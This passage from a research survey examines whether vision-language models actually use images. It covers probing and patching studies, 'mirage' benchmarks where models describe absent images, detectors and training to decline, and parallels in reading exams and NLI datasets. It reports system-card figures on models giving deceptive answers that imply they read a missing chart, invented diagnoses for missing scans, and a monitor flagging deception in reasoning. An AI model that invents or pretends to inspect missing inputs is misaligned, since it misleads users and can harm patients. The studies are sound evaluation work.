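| Clear image | 65.0% | 68.1% | 54.7% |
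| Grayscale image | 61.1% | 63.7% | 51.8% |
| Strongest blur | 37.2% | 34.1% | 34.8% |
| No image | 34.8% | 37.8% | 34.2% |

At the strongest blur, the models did about as well as with no image. This weakens the objection that blurred images still contain enough evidence to answer the questions, at least for the average question at that level of blur. Some questions may still be answerable from the remaining colours and rough layout.

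LLaVA lost the least accuracy under blur and kept the most answers. The table suggests that this was because it had less accuracy to lose, rather than because it was more robust. Clear images raised its accuracy by only 20.5 points over no image, compared with about 30 for the Qwen models.

Covering parts of the image gave similar results. Zhou and colleagues divided each image into 64 squares and covered a quarter, then half, then three quarters of them in gray. Between 48% and 65% of answers stayed the same throughout. This is weaker evidence that the models weren't using the images, since the 16 squares left uncovered may well show the object the question asks about.

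In some cases, the model's explanation shows why its answer stayed the same. When asked what some cows were eating, the larger Qwen model answered "hay" at every level of blur, though the correct answer was "grains." As the blur increased, its explanations went from describing the picture to saying that cows generally eat hay.

### Reading a count from the middle layers

Zhou and colleagues probed the language model itself to look for evidence that a model has but doesn't report. A language model passes each token's vector through a stack of layers (36 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B). Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a second step that processes each token separately. After the final layer, the model predicts the start of its answer from the vector at the last token of the prompt.

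The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer to predict a count (one to nine) from that last token's vector. For the 3B model, the training set was 19,753 ordinary photographs whose objects the model had counted correctly. They then applied the probes to Vo and colleagues' altered images, such as one of an ostrich with three legs.

The analysis covers images for which the models gave the usual count instead of the true one. In 49.8% of these cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model, a probe at some middle layer gave the true count a probability above 50%, but in later layers the usual count became more probable. These failures are consistent with the model having the evidence and not using it. In the remaining failures, the model may simply never have counted correctly. The percentages are somewhat generous, because a case qualifies if the probe is confident at just one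 of several layers.

Zhou and colleagues next tested at which layers this information starts to affect the answer. For each layer, they measured how far the probe's reading moved towards the true count when the normal image was replaced with the altered one, using their 197 image pairs. They compared this with how far the model's output moved. In the 3B model, the two were only weakly related in layers 12 to 23 (slope 0.12) but strongly related in layers 24 to 35 (slope 0.88), counting layers from 0. The other two models also showed a strong relation only in later layers.

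A strong relation at the final layer is almost inevitable, because the model computes its output from that layer's vector. The weak relation halfway through is more informative, since a probe can often already read the count there. But this is a correlation, so it can't show that the late layers cause the answer.

### Swapping internal states

To test for a cause, researchers copy internal vectors from one run of a model into another, a technique called activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a text example:

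1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal vectors.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one vector with the saved one from the same position.
3. Check whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for other layers and positions.

If the swap produces the new answer, the copied vector was sufficient to change the answer in that context. Testing whether a vector is necessary requires disrupting it and checking whether the model's normal behaviour breaks down. That behaviour may continue even if the model uses the vector, because another part of the model may do the same job.

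Zhou and colleagues ran the 3B model on each normal image and replaced the last token's vector at one layer with the vector from the altered image. They measured how much this changed the log-odds of the altered image's true count against the usual count. Swaps in the early and middle layers had almost no effect. The average change then rose from 0.07 just before layer 27 to 0.22 just after it, almost entirely because of that layer's attention step, and reached 0.30 at the end.

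These effects are small. The last figure is the full effect of the altered image on the output, and it multiplies the odds of the true count by only about 1.35. That fits with the model almost always giving the usual count for altered images.

The results also don't show that the model makes no use of visual evidence until layer 27. The researchers swapped only the last token's vector and left the image vectors unchanged. After an early swap, later attention steps could still bring in information from the normal image and undo the change. The jump may mark where information about the count reaches the last token, not where the model starts to use that information.

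Other experiments support this interpretation. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, used the recoloured pictures from Visual CounterFact, such as a blue banana, and copied in vectors from the run with a yellow one. They did this at one layer partway through each of nine models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Replacing only the last token's vector changed the answer from blue to yellow in at most 1% of cases. Replacing the vectors for the image did so in 51–84% of cases, and replacing those for the text in at most 2%. (They also replaced all the vectors at once, with a rate of 60–84%, but that amounts to giving the model the yellow banana.)

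*From Perception to Integration* (Xu, Tiwari and Zhang, 2026) found something similar in newer models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. Replacing the image's vectors with those of another image moved the output towards the other image's answer in early and middle layers, but less consistently at the last layer tested. In late layers, where swapping no longer had a consistent effect, probes could still read some of the relevant properties from the image's vectors, so information can remain readable after the model has finished using it.

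Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also have better evidence than Zhang's blur experiment that models detect what they fail to report. They compared cases where a model named the colour in the picture with cases where it named the usual colour. Probes recovered the true colour about equally well in both. The difference between the vectors for the blue and the yellow banana was also similar in both cases, and it predicted the model's answer barely better than chance. The models therefore seem to represent the true colour even when they give the wrong answer. The results on counts are less clear.

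A readable signal may not be about the image. In *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026), Zhang examined three models' wrong answers on POPE by applying each model's own output step to its middle layers, as if the model had stopped there. In 68–91% of the errors, at least one middle layer favoured the correct answer. Swapping vectors at one position almost never corrected the answer, so Zhang concludes that the signal is present but inactive. But the middle layers had favoured the correct answer in 95–100% of cases where the models wrongly answered "no", and in fewer than 5% where they wrongly answered "yes". The middle layers may favour "yes" whatever the image shows, which would make them appear correct whenever a model wrongly answers "no".

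Some failures fit neither explanation. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, showed models eight cards and asked them to choose a set that met limits on cost, weight and other properties. Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly when it saw them one at a time, but chose a valid set only 19.75% of the time. Given the same facts as text, it succeeded only 33.5% of the time. A model can read the evidence in an image correctly and still be unable to combine it, which is a failure of reasoning more than of vision.

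### Probes for mirages

Probes might also show whether a model that has an image is answering as if it didn't. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of mirages, in which a model describes an image it was never given. They wanted to know whether something similar happens when the image is present.

Nobody can observe this directly, so the researchers labelled replies as a substitute. A reply was "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer with and without the image, in similar words. It was "non-mirage-like" if the model, when it had no image, said that it was uncertain or couldn't answer. To keep the probes from relying on the topic of a question, the researchers paraphrased each question four times and looked for groups with both kinds of reply. The table shows how often simple probes identified the label from the internal vectors of two models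 that were given the image, and how often a classifier identified it from only the words of the reply. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Benchmark | Ovis2.5-2B: probe | Ovis2.5-2B: words | Qwen3-VL-32B: probe | Qwen3-VL-32B: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% | 57.2% | 45.5% |

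The probes did better than the word classifier in every case, but sometimes by very little, and the datasets are small. The one for Ovis on MedXpertQA had only 18 paired examples.

Another type of probe, which used the difference between the vectors with and without the image, scored 71–97%. The label also comes from comparing those two conditions, which may partly explain the high scores.

The main weakness is that a reply can be labeled mirage-like even when the model used the image. A model might answer the Krebs cycle question correctly from the text alone, then answer it correctly again after examining the image. The second reply would count as mirage-like because it matches the first. The probes may therefore be detecting questions that are easy to answer from the text, or questions on which the model is confident.

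Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two causes. Sometimes the model answers from the text alone, and sometimes it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. They base this partly on the higher probe accuracy on VQA-RAD, where the question's wording helps less. Compared with a prompt with no content, reading an MMMU-Pro question typically made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely for Ovis, while reading a VQA-RAD question made it about a third less likely. But MMMU-Pro is multiple-choice and VQA-RAD mostly isn't, which could account for much of that difference. The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis and say that testing it will require changing the internal states, as in the swapping experiments.

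## What released models say when an image is missing

In a blind test, a model gets credit for a correct guess. But if someone's X-ray fails to upload, the model should say there is no X-ray, and a confident guess could do harm even if it is correct. Researchers have also counted how often models answer as though they had an image, a behavior Asadi and colleagues call a mirage. The published rates range from 9% to 100%, and much of that variation comes from differences in the prompt.

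### CharXiv without the charts

CharXiv is a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. In August 2025, OpenAI removed all the charts and gave the questions to two of its reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the older model, o3, gave deceptive responses 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI calls a response deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, for example by implying that it read a chart.

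OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for this situation by removing important content from requests, including images the user was asking about, and rewarding the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. It did the same with broken web-browsing tools, and the deception rate on a test with such tools fell from 61% for o3 to 11% for GPT-5. The improvement was smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that a model should decline to answer. GPT-5 declined 53% of them, compared with 44% for o3. The training may have worked best on situations like the ones it covered, or AbstentionBench may just be harder.

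The improvement on missing charts didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) gives the following rates for the next two versions.

| Rules for the answer's format | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, such as "Only output an integer" | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54.0% |

OpenAI says GPT-5.2 answered because it prioritized following the required format over declining. A model allowed to write only an integer cannot report that the chart is missing without breaking the format. This can explain the difference between GPT-5.2's two rates, but its rate also rose by 20 points under lenient rules, and OpenAI says strict formats were only part of the cause. The 9% for GPT-5 may not be comparable with these figures, because the December test counted any attempt at an answer.

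Deception in ordinary ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6% between the same two versions. Missing images are presumably rare in ordinary traffic, so a model can get much worse at handling them without affecting that figure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a deception check in which GPT-5.4 rewrote the last replies in a representative sample of conversations, and this check has the same limitation. The card also notes that GPT-5.4 asks for much less context than GPT-5.2 in health conversations and does worse there when information may be missing.

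Anthropic runs a related test of "input hallucinations". *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes these as cases where Claude claims to have tools it lacks or invents the content of missing inputs. On prompts that refer to missing context, Opus 4.7 scored 91.8% and Mythos Preview scored 93.8%, according to CCStartup's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026). These scores aren't specific to images, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's.

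### Phantom-0

Asadi and colleagues built Phantom-0, a test for mirages. It has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories, all about images that aren't provided, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The models received the questions with no other instructions. GPT-5 then checked whether each reply mentioned that the image was missing or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither.

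The models included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and on average they produced mirages more than 60% of the time. With no image, Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas licence plate reading BYR 3342 and a crowd of 98 people. When asked which celestial object an image showed, GPT-4.1 answered Saturn and mentioned its rings, Gemini-3-Pro answered Mars, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the Moon.

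The scoring rule is slightly too broad. If a model refused to give a diagnosis for safety reasons but didn't mention the missing image, its reply could count as a mirage even though it described nothing. This may inflate the rates somewhat, but in the examples that Asadi and colleagues published, the models clearly invented what they described.

Asadi and colleagues then added a type of instruction common in evaluations: "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." Most models now produced mirages 90–100% of the time. The instruction implies that there is visual evidence, and the models answered as if there were.

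Adding a false line saying that the message had one attachment also raised the rates greatly. Models normally pointed out missing images more often in the companies' own chat apps than through the programming interface, but with this line the apps did about as badly as the interface. A model that describes an image after reading the line is partly relying on what the user said, so the result doesn't only measure a tendency to invent. But the same thing could easily happen in practice, for example when a hospital's software lists a scan that failed to load.

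### Invented diagnoses

In medicine, the content of a mirage matters as well as its frequency. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose a missing skin photograph, heart tracing, brain scan, chest X-ray or pathology image. They ran each request 200 times, always with the false line about an attachment. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases were more common when counted together. These included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

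This tilt towards disease may come from the models' training images. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) suggest that images get into training data because they show something noteworthy, so a model will tend to invent something noteworthy when an image is missing. A pathology slide, for instance, usually exists because a doctor suspected a disease. Asadi and colleagues didn't compare the invented diagnoses with those for real images of the same kinds, so their experiment can't show whether Gemini-3-Pro exaggerates how common disease is.

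The tilt may not extend to other models or other kinds of question. GPT-5 answered a Phantom-0 question about a chest X-ray with a full report that described no acute abnormality. In the chest X-ray study by Lotfinia and colleagues, one model answered "no" to almost every question about findings when it wasn't given the images. An invented normal result could be as dangerous as an invented disease, because the patient might not get a follow-up.

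### Why the two results differ

GPT-5's 9% on CharXiv is far below the average of more than 60% on Phantom-0, partly because that average includes other companies' models and GPT models with reasoning turned off. OpenAI tested the reasoning version of GPT-5, which it had also trained to handle missing images. The scoring differed too. OpenAI counted deceptive responses, while Asadi and colleagues counted every reply that showed no doubt.

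These differences could easily explain the gap between the two studies. On CharXiv alone, the rate went from 34% for GPT-5.1 to 89% for GPT-5.2 under strict formatting rules, a change about as large as that gap. Ahmed and colleagues found a similar prompt effect when they tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B with black images and wrong images. Telling the model to answer directly raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. A model's mirage rate therefore means little unless the prompt is also given.

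Models can often tell that a question is unanswerable when asked directly. *From Knowing to Abstaining* tested eight open models and three commercial ones on photographs that lacked the evidence a question required. When asked only to answer, the open models declined 11.4% of the unanswerable questions and the commercial models declined 16.3%. When asked to judge whether each question was answerable, the open models correctly identified 78.0% of the unanswerable ones and the commercial models 94.9%.

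Some of that improvement came from the commercial models rejecting more questions of both kinds, since they also rejected 31.6% of the answerable ones, up from 2.0%. Their overall accuracy in separating answerable from unanswerable questions still rose from 57.2% to 81.7%. Much of the failure therefore occurs because models don't check whether they can answer unless prompted to.

### The guessing prompt

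Telling a model that the image is missing can also lower its accuracy, as it did for GPT-5.1 under the guessing prompt. Asadi and colleagues attribute the drop to a change in how the model answers. They think a model told to guess relies conservatively on what the question makes likely, while one that behaves as though it had an image first builds a plausible account of what the image shows, which lets it use hidden patterns.

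An imagined image can't contain new information about the correct answer, because the model makes it up from the question. If Q is the question, A the correct answer and V̂ the imagined image, then

I(A; V̂ | Q) = 0.

When the image is missing, any benefit from describing one has to come from the model making better use of the text. Describing a typical image of a disease could help a model recall facts about it, much as writing out intermediate steps helps with arithmetic. But a model that detected that the image was missing could also describe a typical one.

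The drop could also come from greater caution, shorter reasoning, or two features of the guessing prompt. The prompt required GPT-5.1 to write down a reason for its answer. It also kept the rest of the original prompt, so for two of the three benchmarks it contained both a statement that the image had been removed and an instruction to answer from the provided image.

Changing one part of the prompt at a time would help separate these explanations, as would reporting refusals and reasoning length. Testing models on newly written questions would also help. If the advantage comes from patterns the model learned from public benchmarks, it should mostly disappear on questions without those patterns.

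Benchmark designers may miss some guessable questions if they look for them only by telling a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues make this point, which doesn't depend on their theory of two ways of answering.

### Why a fluent explanation proves little

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a user may take a detailed description of an image as a sign that the model looked at it. On a Phantom-0 question with no image, Gemini-3-Pro invented a molecule and named it in four orderly steps using the standard rules of chemistry. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions that models wrote with images and those they wrote without them.

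A model has learned from many real reports how chest X-rays are described, so it can write a plausible description from the question alone.

How much a description reveals depends on the ratio

P(description | the model used the image) / P(description | it did not).

A model is likely to write "The lungs are clear" whether or not it uses the image, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1 and the sentence is almost no evidence that the model used the image. If a photograph really did show the licence plate BYR 3342 and the model transcribed it correctly, the ratio would be enormous, because nobody could guess the plate from the question. A description is therefore good evidence only if it contains details that the text doesn't suggest and someone has checked them against the image. Even then, it shows only that the model used the image for those details.

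A model's reasoning can show that it is bluffing, for example if the reasoning mentions that there is no image and the answer describes one anyway. If the reasoning doesn't mention that the image is missing, the model may not have noticed. OpenAI had another model read the reasoning of o3 and GPT-5 in real conversations, and it flagged deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. In a validation test, 81% of its flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases.

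### Checking whether the image fits the question

If models often fail to report a bad image, other software could check for one. In June 2026, Miah, Haque and colleagues published a method for this in *Detect Before You Leap*. They paired each question with four images: the correct one, a wrong one of the same kind, a wrong one of a different kind, and a black one. Their test has 19,004 of these combinations from ten areas, including radiology, documents and video.

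The method uses CLIP, a separate model that developers trained to match images with text. At each of CLIP's layers, the method finds the ten image patches that are most similar to the question and averages their similarity. With the correct image, this average tends to rise in the later layers. With a wrong or black image, it rises less or changes erratically. The final score combines four numbers:

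score = 0.50 × final similarity of the whole image + 0.25 × late patch similarity + 0.15 × rise from early to late layers + 0.10 × slope across layers.

This score requires no further training. The full detector adds three signals: a check for blank images, an estimate of whether the image is medical, and the vision-language model's output on whether the image fits. A classifier trained on labelled examples combines them.

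Miah and colleagues calculate the mirage rate as a share of all combinations, including those with the correct image. Since a quarter of the images are correct, a model that always answers has a rate of 75%. The last column multiplies the rate by 4/3 to give the share of bad images for which the model still answers.

| | Published mirage rate | Share of bad images answered |
|---|---|---|
| 14 models without a detector | 57.3–75.0% | 76–100% |
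| CLIP score alone | 7.5% | 10% |
| Full detector | 5.9–7.2% | 8–10% |

The detector also rejects some correct images. In the best result, it classified 88.4% of the combinations correctly and had a mirage rate of 6.4%. The other 5.2% were either correct images that it rejected or harmless confusions between wrong and black images. If all of them were correct images, the detector would have rejected about a fifth of the valid requests.

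All 19,004 combinations include an image. A missing image is easy to handle without AI, because ordinary software can count the attachments before it sends a request. The detector is more useful for catching a wrong image, such as another patient's scan. But it checks only whether the image suits the question, so it won't catch a model that receives the correct image and ignores it.

### Training models to decline

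Ahmed and colleagues tried to change the models themselves, in work from October 2026. They start from the observation that ordinary training gives a model only a limited incentive to look. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image. The best model that ignores images has a higher training loss than the best model that uses them, and the difference is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

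where H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. If four colours are equally likely and the image settles which is correct, the difference is 2 bits. If nine sidewalks in ten are gray and the tenth is brown, it is only 0.47 bits, so the model gains much less by learning to look.

They also argue that training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so training doesn't determine how a model responds to one. This isn't true of GPT-5, because OpenAI included such cases in its training.

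Their remedy, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the projector to match questions with their correct images. The second trains the model on 3,000 questions, each paired with the same four types of image that Miah and colleagues used, to answer when the image is correct and decline otherwise. Across 15 training runs on ten open models, the mirage rate on bad images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The table gives the averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B over four runs.

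| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages with a black image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirages with a wrong image of a different kind | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirages with a wrong image of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Refusals with the correct image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The model improved least on the hardest case, a wrong image of the same kind, and it now refused about one valid request in seven. Other runs had a worse trade-off. One version of InternVL3-8B had a mirage rate of only 2.9%, but it refused 44.3% of valid requests, and its accuracy with correct images fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. The true mirage rates are probably lower both before and after training, because human reviewers agreed with only about 60% of the automated judge's mirage labels.

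The mirage rate depended heavily on the training examples. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with correct images raised it from 44.7% to 96.4%, so ordinary training on visual questions can make it much worse. Adding black images eliminated mirages on black images but left the rate at 91.6% on wrong images. When Ahmed and colleagues instead trained the model to decline unanswerable questions about correct images, the rate was still 77.3%. Training with all four types of image brought it down to 6.1%. The model apparently needs training examples in which the image is the reason to decline, and training on one kind of bad image may not carry over to another.

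A detector can filter out bad images about as well as training with TIDE. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a detector that used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, had the same mirage rate as the TIDE-trained version (6.0%) and rejected slightly fewer valid requests. The trained version correctly answered 45.4% of the questions that had the correct image, compared with 38.4% with the detector. Instructing the original model to abstain when necessary was less effective, with a mirage rate of 7.0% and refusals on 38.0% of valid requests.

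*From Knowing to Abstaining* uses a different training method, in which the model must first write a token that commits it to answering or abstaining. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy in making that choice from 59.3% to 88.7%. The training and test questions were made by the same process, so the gain may be smaller on questions made another way.

Learning to decline doesn't necessarily make a model better at using a valid image. After training with TIDE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B became more likely to decline as Ahmed and colleagues blurred the correct image, so whether it answers depends on visual detail. But its accuracy on HallusionBench, which tests whether answers depend on what an image shows, rose only from 56.2% to 56.7%.

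## Beyond images: text passages, sound, model activations and human test-takers

Reading exams can have the same weakness as visual benchmarks, because students may be able to answer the questions without reading the passage. A student who gets only the questions and answer options is taking a blind test. Education researchers have studied this problem since the 1930s, as Liang (2019) recounts in *Passage Dependence of Multiple-Choice Items in Reading Comprehension*.

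### Reading exams without the passages

In 1964, Preston gave 128 college freshmen 30 five-option questions without the passages. They averaged 8.34 correct answers, while guessing would be expected to yield 6. In the largest study that Liang reviews, from 1973–74, Tuinman tested 9,451 pupils on five standard reading tests. Chance accuracy was 25%, and average scores without the passages ranged from 32% to 50%.

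Tuinman also defined a passage dependence index for single questions:

PDI = 1 − (share of pupils right without the passage) / (share right with it).

This index is one minus the mirage score that Asadi and colleagues introduced half a century later, except that it describes one question answered by many people instead of one model answering many questions. Like the mirage score, it ignores chance accuracy, so a four-option question that depends entirely on the passage can have an index of only 0.75. An earlier index by Pyrczak accounts for chance by subtracting the score without the passage from chance accuracy, but it ignores how much the passage helps.

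The best-known dispute concerned the SAT, a US college admissions exam. In *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT* (1990), Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues ran two experiments with 197 college students, who scored well above chance without the passages. In one experiment, some students first had 15 minutes of coaching, which made no significant difference.

FairTest's *Selected Annotated Bibliography on The SAT* (2002), compiled by a group critical of standardized tests, gives figures from a 1994 follow-up. Students without the passages answered 36% of the questions correctly on the old SAT and 43% on the revised one, with chance at 20%. If a student knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, blind accuracy is B = k + (1 − k)c, so

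k = (B − c) / (1 − c).

This gives 20% for the old exam and 29% for the new one, so the questions and options were about as useful as knowing the answers to those shares of the items.

Katz and colleagues also found that students who did well without the passages tended to have high verbal SAT scores, and that the same questions were hard with and without the passages. They concluded that the task depends substantially on factors unrelated to understanding the passages. The correlations alone don't prove this. If the passages raised every student's score by 40 points, the students would still rank in the same order and the correlation would be perfect. But the SAT exists to rank applicants, so it matters if a test without passages would rank them similarly.

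### How the test makers responded

The organizations behind the SAT accepted that students could beat chance without reading the passages, and asked how they did it. Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave students questions like those planned for the revised exam, without the passages, and asked what strategies they used. They most often mentioned choosing answers consistent with the other questions and working out the missing passage's theme from the whole set of questions. These strategies also worked better than the others.

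Viadero (1994) reported in *Testing Column* that the study compared 350 high school juniors, who answered without the passages, with 10,000 students who had taken the exam with them. The juniors did better than chance but worse than the other students, trailing them by up to 21 percentage points on some questions. Powers and Wilson describe their sample as verbally able, so the comparison understates how much the passages help if the larger group was more typical.

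Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, defended the exam on similar grounds. They found that students who weren't shown a passage guessed better when it had more questions, because each question gave clues to the others. They argued that searching for a coherent theme is also part of normal reading, and concluded that the SAT reading test is probably valid.

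Clues from other questions can't fully explain how students beat chance without reading the passage. In a 1991 study, Katz, Blackburn and Lautenschlager scrambled the questions to stop students from combining clues about the same passage. According to FairTest's summary, these students did not score significantly lower than those who got the questions in their normal order, and both groups beat chance. The study had only 126 students, according to Liang, so it could have missed a modest effect.

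Freedle and Kostin had also tried to predict how hard each question was, using 46 features of the passages and 19 of the questions. According to the summary by Katz and his co-authors in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, the passage features sometimes explained more than half of the variation in difficulty, and the question features explained little. This is some evidence that the passages matter. But the larger number of passage features gave them more opportunities to fit the data, and a difficult passage may lead people to write difficult questions.

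Katz, Johnson and Pohl tested the revised exam in *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* (1999). They again found that test-takers scored far above chance without the passages, and they judged more than 60% of the items to be flawed.

Students who work out a missing passage's theme from ten questions are using a real verbal skill, and a college may want to select for it. But that skill is different from understanding a passage, and the difference can matter a lot for some test-takers. Liang describes a 2006 study by Keenan and Betjemann of the Gray Oral Reading Test, in which undergraduates without the passages beat chance on 86% of the questions. Children with a reading disability did as well as other children on the questions that didn't need the passage, and worse on those that did. A test made mostly of guessable questions could therefore miss a child's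 reading disability.

### Stories, facts and options

How much a reader needs the passage to answer questions about it depends partly on whether it is a story or an informational text. Readers may already know the facts in an informational text, but they can't know what happens in an invented story without reading it. According to Liang, Sparfeldt and colleagues gave 764 fourth graders questions from an international reading study. Without the texts, the children did no better than chance on two stories but beat chance on an informational text. In Liang's own experiment with 343 students in Guangzhou, questions about stories also depended more on the passage than questions about expository texts did.

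In a third version of the international test, the children saw only the answer options and never beat chance. Language models often do much better with the options alone. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) gave models a few worked examples and the options of multiple-choice questions, but not the questions themselves. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the models scored significantly higher than a program that always gives the most common answer. Larger models tended to score higher.

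The "artifacts" in the title are patterns such as a difference in style between right and wrong options. Abduction here means working out what the question must have been, much as the SAT students worked out a passage's theme. A high score with only the options doesn't show whether a model used artifacts or abduction. The larger models' higher scores fit both explanations, since larger models may be better at detecting style and at guessing the question. The paper recommends reporting the options-only score next to the ordinary one and writing right and wrong options by the same method.

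The students also had an advantage over models because they saw several questions about the same passage, whereas a benchmark usually gives a model one question at a time. A model can combine clues from other items only if it has trained on them or can access them, like some of the attackers in Song and colleagues' video audit.

### People who answer without the picture

In the 2015 VQA study, people scored 83% with the photographs and 41% without them. With only a written caption, they scored 57% on a smaller sample, so a general description of a photograph helped much less than seeing it.

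For a multiple-choice version of the test, Agrawal and colleagues had three people guess the answer to each question without seeing the photograph. They included these guesses among each question's 18 options so that common sense would often lead to a wrong one. The question-only network still scored 55.9%, over five points more than on the free-text version, and adding the photographs again raised the score by only about seven points. Options that mislead a person using common sense don't necessarily mislead a network that has learned a dataset's common answers.

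Two other studies from 2015 gave similar results for people. In *Visual7W* (2015), which has four options per question, people scored 35.3% without the image and 96.6% with it. Without the image, they did best on "why" questions, at 43.9%, presumably because people do things for familiar reasons. These scores are based on majority votes of five people, so one person's score might be different.

*Ask Your Neurons* (2015) used questions without answer options, and people who couldn't see the images answered only 7.9% correctly. A network trained on the questions alone scored 17.2%, close to the 19.4% of the best network that also had the images. As with VQA, the human score greatly underestimated how well a trained network could do without the images.

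### Hypotheses without premises

Two papers in 2018 made hypothesis-only models a standard check on datasets for natural language inference. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues used a classifier that counts words and pairs of neighbouring words in the hypothesis. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label scores 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more kinds of text, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

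To find the words that gave the answers away, they calculated the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ].

The pointwise mutual information between a word and a label is zero if the word is equally common with every label. If a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, but 90% of the hypotheses containing a particular word are, the value for that word and the contradiction label is log 2.7.

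Words such as "nobody" and "never" pointed to contradiction, because the easiest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. Generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" pointed to entailment. Crowd workers who needed a neutral sentence often added a purpose that the premise didn't mention. For example, when the premise described a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she was doing it to help provide for her family. The workers may have picked up some of these habits from their instructions, where the entailment example described two dogs running through a field as animals outdoors, and the neutral example added that the dogs were running to catch a stick.

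Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into "easy" ones, which the classifier had answered correctly without the premise, and "hard" ones, which it had not. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers conclude that the models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. But a model that used only the classifier's clues would have failed nearly all of the hard items, so the score of 72.7% suggests that the model was also using the premise. The later experiments with edited premises confirmed this for similar models.

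Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a neural network on ten datasets, giving it the hypothesis but not the premise. On six of them, it did significantly better than always choosing the most common label. It scored 69.0% on SNLI. On SPR, a dataset converted automatically from another task, it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result with both sentences (80.6%).

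They drew the same distinction between knowledge shortcuts and statistical shortcuts. A model that rejects a hypothesis because the claim is false in the real world is using world knowledge, which might count as part of understanding language, but a model needs no such knowledge to reject a hypothesis because it contains "nobody".

The result on DPR, one of the datasets on which the network failed, depends heavily on the model. DPR tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The premise might be that people raise dogs because they are obedient, and the hypothesis that people raise dogs because dogs are obedient. Poliak and colleagues expected this format to favour a hypothesis-only model because the hypothesis repeats nearly everything in the premise, but their network scored about 50%, no better than guessing. Common sense is enough to tell that "People raise dogs because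 dogs are afraid of thieves" is unlikely to be right. A current language model would probably also rate it as unlikely, and might do well on DPR without the premises.

Replacing the crowd workers with language models hasn't removed the clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) had three language models write hypotheses, then trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. The classifiers again scored well above what always guessing the most common label would achieve. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on the other models' hypotheses than on SNLI's human-written ones, so the models' writing seems to share patterns that differ somewhat from those in people's writing.

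Researchers were still trying to counter the original clues in April 2026. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reduces the weight of training examples that a hypothesis-only model can answer. Removing this step lowered accuracy on SNLI by 0.2 points. Such a small change on the ordinary test is weak evidence of whether the method works, because the clues in the hypotheses are as useful there as in training.

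### Reading benchmarks without the passage or the question

Reading-comprehension benchmarks for models pair a passage with a question, and researchers can remove either one. To test both kinds of removal, Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained models on data in which the questions belonged to other passages, or in which the passages were random words with the possible answers scattered among them. The table shows some of their results. The figures for SQuAD are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words, and the others are accuracies.

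| Benchmark | Both | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
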